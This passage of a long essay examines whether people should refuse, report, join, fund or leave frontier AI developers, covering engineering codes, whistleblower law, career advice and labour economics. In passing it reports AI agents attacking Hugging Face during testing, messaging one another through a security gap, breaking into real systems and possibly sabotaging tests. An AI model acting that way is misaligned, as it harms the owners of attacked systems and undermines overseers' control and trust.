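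Philosophers disagree about when an engineer must go public. Richard De George, writing about the Ford Pinto and its vulnerable fuel tank, thought that engineers may go public if a product threatens serious harm and they have exhausted the internal channels. They must do so only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial outsider and strong reasons to think disclosure would prevent the harm. Few people at AI developers could meet that test for a risk of AI takeover.

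Michael Davis objected that De George's conditions would excuse almost everyone, since whistleblowers seldom have proof or prevent the harm. He instead based the duty on complicity, so that engineers must speak out if they justifiably believe that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their work will contribute to it if they stay silent. On his view, a researcher who trains models is much more likely to have this duty than an electrician, whose complicity is slight.

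The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review gives guidance on hypothetical cases. In 1965 it decided that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to help make it, even though they would probably lose their jobs. In 1982 it considered an engineer at a defence company who kept protesting about a subcontractor's poor and expensive work. The board thought he had a right to continue but, because public safety was not at stake, no duty to do so.

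It seems reasonable to require less proof for refusing than for reporting. The consequences of refusing fall mostly on the engineer herself, but if she accuses someone publicly, she asks other people to act on her claim and may ruin a reputation. A well-founded suspicion could be enough for her to refuse, even if it would not be enough to accuse her employer of endangering the public.

### A weak bridge and a disputed probability

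The codes are easiest to apply to a specific defect. If an engineer calculates that a girder will not carry its load, a colleague can check the calculation, and a published standard sets the margin of safety. Christiano's estimate of a roughly 10% risk of AI takeover within a year is much harder to check. Another expert can look at the same evidence and put the risk near zero, and there is no agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable.

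Engineers routinely design for harms that are only probable, such as floods expected once in a century, but for floods they have decades of river records and largely agree on how to use them. They have no agreed method for estimating the risks of AI. This matters most for the NSPE's duty to withdraw, which depends on a breach of "applicable engineering standards". Nobody has written such standards for training runs, so an engineer cannot show that a run breaches them.

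The ACM's wording fits AI better. The ACM asks for extraordinary care with machine learning, and says that a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment, "or it should not be deployed". A strict reading might rule out releasing many advanced models, though developers could reply that they reassess their models all the time. The rule also concerns deployment, so it may not cover incidents during testing, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

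Engineers at AI developers also find ordinary defects, such as the gap that let OpenAI's agents message one another. An engineer who noticed that gap beforehand could have demonstrated it to anyone, and under both the ACM and IEEE codes she should have reported it. The codes are useful for specific failures like this one, but much less useful to someone who thinks the whole project should stop.

The codes give even less guidance to a chip engineer, since her chips work as intended and any danger comes from what customers do with them. The ACM asks computing professionals to consider whether the results of their work will be used responsibly, but does not tell them what to do if the answer is no.

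The ACM last revised its code in 2018 and the NSPE in 2019, before today's AI agents existed. The UK's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April 2026, partly because of the rise of AI (ICE, 2026).

### What can an employer do to someone who refuses?

Every US state except Montana presumes that employment is "at will", which means that either side can end it at any time without giving a reason. An engineer can therefore quit an AI developer when she chooses, though she may forfeit unvested shares. Staying but refusing to work on a particular project is legally riskier, because the employer can usually fire her for it.

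Most US states make an exception to at-will employment when a dismissal violates public policy. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a worker sue an oil company for allegedly firing him because he refused to help fix petrol prices. The exception may not protect an engineer who is fired for refusing to train a powerful AI model, because such training, unlike price-fixing, is generally not a crime.

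*Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, which New Jersey's Supreme Court also decided in 1980, is closer to the situation of a worried AI researcher. Grace Pierce was the only physician on a team developing a liquid medicine for diarrhoea, intended partly for infants. The formula contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. Pierce refused to continue, the company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. The court accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy, but Pierce lost because experts disagreed about saccharin and nothing in her profession's ethics clearly forbade the research. An engineer who refuses to work on AI because of a disputed estimate of its danger would face much the same problem.

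Federal workplace safety rules protect some refusals, but only when the workers themselves are in danger. An electrician who reasonably fears electrocution can refuse to work on a live panel if there is no time to get the hazard fixed through normal channels. The rules don't protect a refusal based on what AI might do to other people.

New York is an exception. Its law protects employees who refuse to take part in an employer's activity if they reasonably believe that it breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It is unclear whether a court would consider a risk of AI takeover specific. Even so, an engineer in a developer's New York office has a stronger legal case than a colleague who refuses the same project in San Francisco.

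### Who do the whistleblower laws cover?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important US law written for people who work at AI developers. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's safety requirements. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

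The definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security specialist who checks whether agents can escape their test environment probably qualifies. Coxon worked on pretraining before he resigned, so someone in his old job might not qualify. The list of protected reports does not include telling a newspaper.

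| Law | Whom it protects | Employees of suppliers | Refusing to do the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes managing the most serious safety risks | Not covered | Not protected |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general who report suspected violations of the law | Covered | Protected if the work would break the law |
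| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Covered for what their own employer does | Protected if they reasonably believe the activity is illegal or a substantial and specific public danger |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work | Covered | Not protected |

California's general labour law protects a chip engineer who reports a crime, but SB 53 does not protect her if she reports that a customer is taking a grave but lawful risk. An engineer in Google's cloud division does work for a developer, but he is unlikely to have the safety responsibilities that SB 53 requires for protection.

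The EU's whistleblower directive extends protection further along the supply chain, to people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and also covers shareholders and job applicants. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. A whistleblower's report must still concern a breach of the rules, and whistleblowers can go public only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger. Someone in San Francisco can also send information to the EU's AI Office, which opened a confidential channel in November 2025, but would find it hard to use EU law to challenge a dismissal in California.

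In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken the law. The bill was still in committee at the start of 2026.

Congress has gone further for nuclear power. Federal law protects employees of nuclear plant operators and their contractors when they report violations or refuse to take part in them, provided they have told the employer what is illegal. A similar law for AI could cover electricians as well as researchers, but it would do little for either until AI developers were subject to safety rules.

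### Why do people stay silent?

These laws help only people who speak up, and many apparently do not. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

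The 82% figure is less alarming than it looks. The question combined safety with capability and accuracy, so it counted workers who said nothing about an exaggerated product demo as well as those who suspected that a model was sabotaging its tests. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do, which suggests that some of them kept quiet about marketing. Someone who kept quiet once and spoke up ten times would also count. And "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, so the figure is weak evidence of how often workers at those companies keep quiet.

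In research by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. These employees used AI at work but did not build it. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes an earlier report for the US government, which found that workers at some leading AI companies had significant concerns about safety.

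US law handles the fears reported in the Movchan survey badly. SB 53 can stop a developer from punishing its own safety staff, but it does not require rivals to hire them afterwards. The EU directive counts industry-wide blacklisting as retaliation, although an informal blacklist would be hard to prove. No whistleblower law pays people for the shares they give up by resigning. A safety researcher who has evidence of a specific danger and is thinking of leaving would therefore usually be better protected if she reported it before resigning.

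## Can working for or funding a developer make it safer?

Some people who think AI developers are taking unacceptable risks still go to work for one because they expect the company to be safer with them there. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he studied the risks of advanced AI. In late 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits and says that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined because he thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it and because he might do more good there than anywhere else, though he is not confident about either.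 Some investors reason similarly about their money.

### The careful-developer argument

The case for joining or funding such a company has four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. A careful developer with some of the best models can reduce the danger in ways that outsiders and weaker companies cannot.
3. These benefits outweigh the harm the developer does by speeding up the race.
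4. A careful person who works for the developer, or invests in it, adds more to the benefits than to the harm.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defends the first premise in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. If everyone who considers AI extremely dangerous refused to go near an AI company, he expects that progress would slow only a little, because plenty of other people want to win and would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, but thinks this way of slowing it would do more harm than good. He also rejects Häggström's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks many AI companies don't want to hold back at all.

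People who want a global halt reject the first premise. They point out that most Americans support regulating AI and that a crisis can change politics quickly, and they think treating a halt as impossible helps make it so. This is compatible with much of what Karnofsky says. He describes a boycott by worried people, which would leave everyone else free to continue, while a government halt would bind everyone. He agrees that the risk cannot become low without government policy.

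His claim that developers do not want to slow down looks weaker than it did in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If companies press on because they expect others to, as Christiano says, and several leading companies would slow down if the rest did, the prisoner's dilemma describes their position fairly well. Amodei still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

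To support the second premise, Karnofsky describes three ways a leading developer can help. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can become known as the responsible employer, so that rivals have to become more responsible to compete for staff. And it can inform the public about how the most powerful models behave in tests and in ordinary use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more generally that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, so he objects to treating it as fixed.

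Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts this only if the problems are ones Anthropic's methods can solve. He thinks Anthropic could make AI safe if that mainly takes competence and people who care, but that if the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is grim for everyone, including the most careful company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, has said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Carlsmith similarly thinks the best available plan is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem, and that nobody should bet everyone's lives on that.

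Coxon attacked the third premise when he resigned from Anthropic. He thought the safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports his charge that Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating each other than about safety. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) adds that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. The argument is weak here because any company that considers itself the most careful can use it to justify almost anything that keeps it ahead, and several companies can do so at once.

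The fourth premise is about the individual, and it can be true even if the third is false. Carlsmith knows people doing safety work at institutions he thinks are probably harmful overall, and he believes they are right to be there. Someone who protects a reckless company's models from theft might reduce the danger even though the company increases it. Conversely, many jobs at a careful company may contribute to safety only by helping the company grow.

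### Two kinds of career advice

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), 80,000 Hours says the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. It recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and information security. It thinks most other jobs, including those in sales, fundraising, human resources and research on more capable models, mainly speed up AI. It suggests avoiding these unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders and structure enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

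The charity 80,000 Hours thinks working for an AI developer suits some people much better than others. In its view, a good candidate understands the risks, resists social pressure, and has enough savings to leave. The charity discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. These ties are a potential conflict of interest, though they don't make its advice wrong.

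A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, always says no when software engineers ask whether to work at a leading AI developer. The writer argues that these developers mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, that none of them is on track to control it, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses further scaling. The writer recommends policy organisations or independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research instead.

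For most jobs, the two sets of advice are nearly the same. An engineer following either would usually turn down a job making models more capable, and 80,000 Hours also lists METR and Redwood among its alternatives. The two differ mainly on safety researchers and security specialists, and on whether other workers could make an exception for an unusually responsible company.

80,000 Hours also responds to the argument that someone else would take a harmful job anyway. A company normally offers a job to the applicant it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the person with the offer would probably do more harm than the runner-up. Careful applicants often hope they would do less harm than a replacement because they care more about safety. A job can involve both effects, but when the job is to make models more capable, skill seems likely to matter more than private worries.

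The charity notes that many of the same considerations apply to hardware companies such as NVIDIA. The argument for taking part is much weaker there, because a chip engineer has little say over how a developer trains or tests its models, and an electrician has none. They might still have good reasons to do the work, but making the developer safer from inside is rarely one of them.

### Does safety work also speed up AI?

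Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, is the usual example of safety work that can also speed up AI development. It made models easier to control, but it also made chatbots much more useful, which brought in customers and investment. 80,000 Hours accepts that the method arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

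By contrast, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that such research does more harm than good. He argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building those capabilities. He also thinks a visible safety team helps a developer recruit idealistic researchers and win over politicians, which would mean a safety researcher could do harm even if her research never made a model more capable.

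Some jobs also have misleading titles. In the discussion under *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, warned that a company can easily call a job "AI safety" when the work mainly increases revenue. He thought worse of people who did such work under that label than of those who openly worked on capabilities. An applicant can partly check for this by asking who uses the team's results. If the results go straight into the next product, the job is probably at least partly capabilities work. Preventing the theft of a model is more clearly safety work, because it doesn't make the model more capable.

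A few people think that speeding up AI could be safer because it could avoid what they call a hardware overhang. If research slows while the world keeps making more chips, a later breakthrough could run on a huge stock of computers at once and leave society little time to adapt. Ellen replies that the supply of chips depends on AI developers, whose demand has led manufacturers to expand. This objection seems strong, given how much of NVIDIA's revenue comes from data centres. Slower AI research would probably slow the growth in chip supply too, though likely with some lag.

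Even specialists disagree about particular safety methods, so it is hard to say in general whether safety research inside developers reduces risk. But the case for joining is clearly better when the work needs access to the best models, addresses a specific danger, and produces something outsiders can use. A researcher who could do equally good work at an independent group has much less reason to join a developer.

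### Can employees stay independent?

Joining a developer to make it safer only works if the employee keeps her own judgement, and the job makes that harder. Much of her pay comes as shares, so she may lose money if the company puts safety first. Jacob Coxon says he left Anthropic before his shares vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), but many people would have waited.

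Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and family. He admits that this creates a conflict of interest, especially if Anthropic ever has to decide whether to drop out of the race. An Anthropic employee commented under his essay that the value of the shares had almost no effect on his own judgement. He thought his friends, his status and the wish to belong influenced him much more. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. That is a good reason to discount the employee's assurance about money, but he may well be right about friends and status, and refusing shares would not reduce their influence.

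Companies can also restrict what people say. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. William Saunders, who was pressed to sign one after three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, says in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people who refused could have lost shares worth millions of dollars that they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

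Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that the company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but that he can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says that if this arrangement stops working, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is further evidence that its staff can say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. But both men were well known before they spoke, and a junior engineer might not feel as safe speaking out.

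80,000 Hours advises employees to keep close friends outside the company, live on less than they earn, and stay ready to resign. Ellen points out that managers can still move a safety researcher to product work she never agreed to do. She must then comply or lose her job, and although her savings would let her leave, either choice ends her safety work.

### Do insiders gain influence?

Even 80,000 Hours says that changing a company's culture should not be a main reason for joining. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum is more pessimistic, arguing that a new employee would have to reach a senior position without absorbing the company's outlook, and then push the company against its financial interests. The writer adds that many safety-focused people have left OpenAI for various reasons, and that those who remain must use their limited influence carefully to keep their positions.

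Some people would join mainly to warn others if something terrible were about to happen. But companies show their most sensitive work to few people, so a newcomer may never see the crucial evidence. She can probably also blow the whistle only once, because her employer will keep her away from sensitive work afterwards. Since the danger is likely to grow gradually, she may keep waiting for clearer evidence until it is too late.

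Good evidence of inside influence would be a decision that slowed a developer down or cost it money, with a record of employees arguing for it and some reason to think it would not have happened otherwise. The developer would also have to stick to the decision once doing so became expensive. Very few known cases come close to meeting these conditions.

Saunders gives the best first-hand account. When OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for grading how dangerous its models are, the first draft did not say whether the company would release a model in the highest risk category, "Critical". A senior executive suggested that the company might want to in some situations. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models in the two highest categories unless it could first reduce the risk. The employees had changed a written policy, but the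 chief executive kept the final decision. Many or all of those who had objected later left, so fewer remained to hold OpenAI to its commitment.

OpenAI's superalignment team is a discouraging example. The company publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, which the team reportedly never received. Several senior members resigned in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Yet OpenAI's employees had great influence when they acted together. When the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, allegedly for dishonesty, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive. Employees who want more caution can also organise, as in Alexander Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind, but they are less likely to have such wide support.

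There is more evidence that a careful company can influence its rivals. In 2023, Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable policies within about a year. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced the others. This is what Karnofsky's race to the top would look like, although publishing a policy is only a first step.

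Anthropic has also accepted delays. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei says the company held back its model Mythos for four months. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

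These decisions probably required Anthropic to give something up, which makes them better evidence than statements about its values. They support the claim that a leading developer will sometimes slow down for safety, but are much weaker evidence of an ordinary employee's influence. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the latest delay, but it followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, a widely read resignation, and months of outside pressure. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its safety staff, its leaders, Coxon's departure or the threat of regulation mattered most. A six-week delay will do little to slow the race unless other developers do something similar.

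### Saunders's principles for joining a race

Saunders wanted rules that would still work for someone whose judgement had gone wrong, since an insider may be biased or misinformed without knowing it. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people, on the grounds that it is better for the world if you win than if a rival does. By this definition, an employee of a leading Western developer who would prefer the whole field to go more slowly is working for a company in a race. His eight principles, in brief, are:

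1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority possible for decisions that could lead to disaster, and involve people who have no stake in the result.
2. Impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater.
3. Write down the conditions under which you would stop racing, and have a plan for stopping.
4. Find out how close your rivals really are.
5. Compare the harm of a rival winning with the danger of the race itself.
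6. Make a serious attempt at alternatives, such as negotiation.
7. Do not give power to people or institutions that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer keep to your principles. The safest default is then to leave.

Saunders resigned from OpenAI because he thought it was failing several of these tests. He saw almost no serious attempt to find an alternative to racing, and he had lost trust in the company's leaders. His model for the third principle is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project out of fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb and resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not get one.

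AI has no equally obvious stopping point. An interviewer asked Karnofsky what would make him halt, and a reader of Carlsmith's essay quoted his answer. Karnofsky said he would want no part in a system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would first ask whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act. He did not think he could name in advance a test result that would settle the question. His answer is honest, but it leaves the decision to people who will be under enormous pressure to continue, which Saunders's third principle is meant to prevent.

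In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable said that this work reduces existential risk on balance, but gave about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. The employee also thought that doing such work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

Whether that gamble is reasonable depends on how much good the work does if the employee is right. Suppose it does good *b* with 75% probability and harm *h* with 25% probability. The expected good exceeds the expected harm only if 0.75*b* > 0.25*h*, so *b* must be more than a third of *h*. If *b* and *h* are equal, the expected good is three times the expected harm. Saunders suggests that, because estimates like these are so unreliable, benefits perhaps ten times the harms could justify a serious risk to other people. By that standard, the employee's gamble fails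 unless *b* is more than three times *h*.

Saunders wrote his standard mainly for companies and governments, so it may be too strict for one employee's career choice. But an employee who admits to a one in four chance of doing immense harm should at least be able to say what evidence would make them stop.

### Investing in AI and giving away the proceeds

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn has long worried that AI could destroy humanity. He says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors without him. He also says that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most if AI progresses quickly, which is also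 when his AI investments should do best.

The first of these grounds is the investor's version of replaceability, and critics doubt that other investors could have fully replaced the safety-minded ones. Anthropic might have found it harder to start if investors known for worrying about AI had refused, especially if the wider AI safety community had also withheld support. Tallinn thinks it would have raised as much from ordinary venture capital funds, perhaps on better terms. He grants that safety-minded investors may have helped it recruit its first staff. If he is right about the money, his investment may have mattered more as an endorsement than as funding.

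Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down an opportunity to invest in Anthropic, partly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk. He also worried that owning a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn agrees that signalling approval is a real drawback, and says it made him hesitate, but it is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

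Investors may also find it awkward to criticise a company they partly own. One critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a start-up before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of joining could read them and the founders would be under pressure to respond. He would give up little by doing this, and it would also partly address the problem of endorsement.

Tallinn also sees some force in another objection, that he should consider what would happen if everyone who reasons as he does made the same choice. One worried investor may be easy to replace, but many worried investors following the same policy could move a lot more money. Dai is sceptical of this argument, even though it supports his own decision. He doubts that people's choices are similar enough for one person's decision to tell us much about anyone else's, and prefers to rely on ordinary morality.

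Tallinn concedes that illiquidity, the difficulty of selling a stake, is a serious problem. Valuable shares in a private company may fund no research if they can't be sold, and he says his policy works poorly if transformative AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, which raised $81 billion, eased this problem for its early investors, although such investors often have to wait some months before they can sell. That delay matters to anyone who thinks the next year or two will be decisive.

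### Owning AI shares as a hedge

Tallinn's third argument also applies to people with ordinary savings. The strategy, which some donors call mission hedging, is to hold assets that gain value when the donor's cause most needs money.

Suppose a donor has $100,000 to invest and thinks that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An ordinary fund would grow to $110,000 either way. AI shares would be worth $200,000 if progress is fast and $20,000 if it is slow, which also averages $110,000. Suppose also that a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if progress is fast, because the danger is more urgent. The table's unit is the good that one donated dollar does when progress is slow.

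| Investment | Good done if progress is fast | Good done if progress is slow | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fund | 330,000 | 110,000 | 220,000 |
| AI shares | 600,000 | 20,000 | 310,000 |

On average, the AI shares do about 41% more good than the ordinary fund, even though they earn no more money. But this result depends entirely on the assumption that money is more useful when progress is fast. If a dollar does only half as much good when progress is fast as when it is slow, perhaps because there is no time left to hire and train researchers, the averages become 82,500 for the ordinary fund and 60,000 for the AI shares. A donor who expects AI to advance within months might therefore do better to give the money away now.

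The table also leaves out any harm from the investment. This matters most if the donor buys new shares in a funding round, because the developer then has her $100,000 to spend on AI. In that case, the hedge in the first example would be worthwhile only if the extra AI development did less harm than safety work worth 90,000 of these dollars could prevent. The more easily other investors could replace her, the easier that condition is to meet.

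Employees can follow the same strategy with their pay. According to an Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's essay, the company matches share donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their holdings, and from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee who pledged $1 million in shares could direct $4 million to charity. Habryka has called earning money from AI capabilities work in order to donate it more reprehensible than defrauding customers to fund charities. He later added that the average capabilities researcher does less harm than a fraudster on the scale of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

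Even if that comparison is excessive, the effect of such donations on their recipients is a concern. If safety research groups come to depend on gifts of Anthropic shares, they will have less to spend whenever the share price falls, including when it falls because Anthropic has slowed down.

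## What does a developer lose when a researcher or engineer leaves?

An employee who concludes that she cannot make a developer safer from inside can still leave. How much the developer loses depends on whom it can hire to replace her and how much more it has to pay the replacement.

Each person who refuses the work shrinks the pool of willing workers a little. The employer can raise pay to attract people who would have worked elsewhere, settle for someone less suited, or leave the job empty. Economists use two numbers to predict how much work goes undone. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the pool of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers cut their hiring for the same rise. If a small share of the pool drops out, the fraction of those people whom the industry ends up replacing is roughly

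replaceability = *s* / (*s* + *d*)

Refusing to work on advanced AI reduces the industry's workforce much more when the skill is scarce. As an invented example, suppose 10% of qualified people refuse and *d* is 0.5. If newcomers can learn the skill quickly, *s* might be 2. The industry then replaces 80% of the refusers, ends up with about 2% fewer workers and pays each about 4% more. If the skill takes years of rare experience, *s* might be only 0.1. The industry then replaces about 17% of the refusers, ends up with about 8% fewer workers and pays each about 17% more.

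A single company has a higher *s* than the industry because it can also hire from its rivals. A developer that will pay almost anything for researchers has a very low *d*, so refusals cost it a lot of money without reducing its staff by much.

### Evidence from sudden deaths

Resignations are a poor way to measure how replaceable someone is, because people often leave companies that are already in trouble. Some economists have instead studied unexpected deaths, which usually have nothing to do with the firm's prospects.

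Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022) used German social security records to follow small firms after about 34,000 such deaths. For several years afterwards, the remaining workers earned more and were more likely to stay. Their pay should not have changed if the firms could easily have hired replacements. Most of the gains went to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. When a manager or highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, presumably because their work had depended on that person. Firms had more trouble where few outsiders did the same kind of work.

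A developer with thousands of employees can fill a vacancy from another team, which a small German firm often can't. The finding about scarce occupations probably applies better to AI developers, since few people anywhere have helped train the largest models.

Research may depend more on particular people than most work does. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) looked at American inventors whose co-inventors died young. Eight years later, the survivors were earning about 4% less, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was down by about 15%.

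Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found something similar among academics in *Superstar Extinction* (2010). They studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The scientists' co-authors went on to publish 5% to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. Output fell most among co-authors who worked on similar questions, which suggests that losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing the star's help in getting grants or jobs.

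*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), which Azoulay and Graff Zivin wrote with Christian Fons-Rosen, examines how the deaths of 452 stars affected their fields. The stars' collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but outsiders published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. So a star can be very hard for close colleagues to replace and still be replaceable for the field, although the newcomers brought different ideas.

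These results probably set an upper limit on the effect of a typical AI engineer's departure, because most engineers are not stars. A researcher who moves to a rival also takes her knowledge with her, so the industry loses much less than it would if she died. But a gap could matter more in AI, because outsiders had years to fill the gaps in biology, while even a one-year gap at an AI developer could last for several generations of models.

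### Do people charge more for work they think is wrong?

The economist Robert Frank asked students at Cornell University to choose between pairs of similar jobs with the same pay, and reported the results in *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996). Nearly nine in ten would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes. They said they would want an average of about $24,000 more a year to switch to Camel, with a median of $15,000. The students may have exaggerated, since they were not turning down real salaries.

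In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found from labour-market data that jobs people consider immoral pay more. Other features of those jobs might explain the difference, so they also set up a labour market in a laboratory. Immoral work again paid more, and the participants who minded it least were the most likely to take it.

That second finding limits what refusers can achieve by making hiring more expensive. An employer only has to pay enough to fill its last vacancy, not enough to persuade the average reluctant engineer. If plenty of good applicants have no objection to the work, the extra pay needed could be close to zero. It becomes large when an employer needs so many skilled people that it has to recruit some who would rather not do the work.

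Competition for AI researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). But we can learn little about moral objections from these packages, because developers would bid for scarce researchers even if nobody objected. Some researchers also say they care more about other things than money. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

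### Does a reputation for safety attract staff?

If people want more money for objectionable work, they may accept less from an employer they admire. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List tested this by setting up a company and hiring people for it. Advertising the work as socially beneficial attracted 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay rise would have. The people it attracted were also more productive. However, the jobs were nothing like AI research.

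SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

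Safety is only one possible reason for this. Anthropic was also smaller and growing quickly, and its shares were becoming much more valuable. People also leave Google DeepMind for reasons other than safety. When several senior researchers left in June 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) treated the departures as a problem for Alphabet's position in the AI race.

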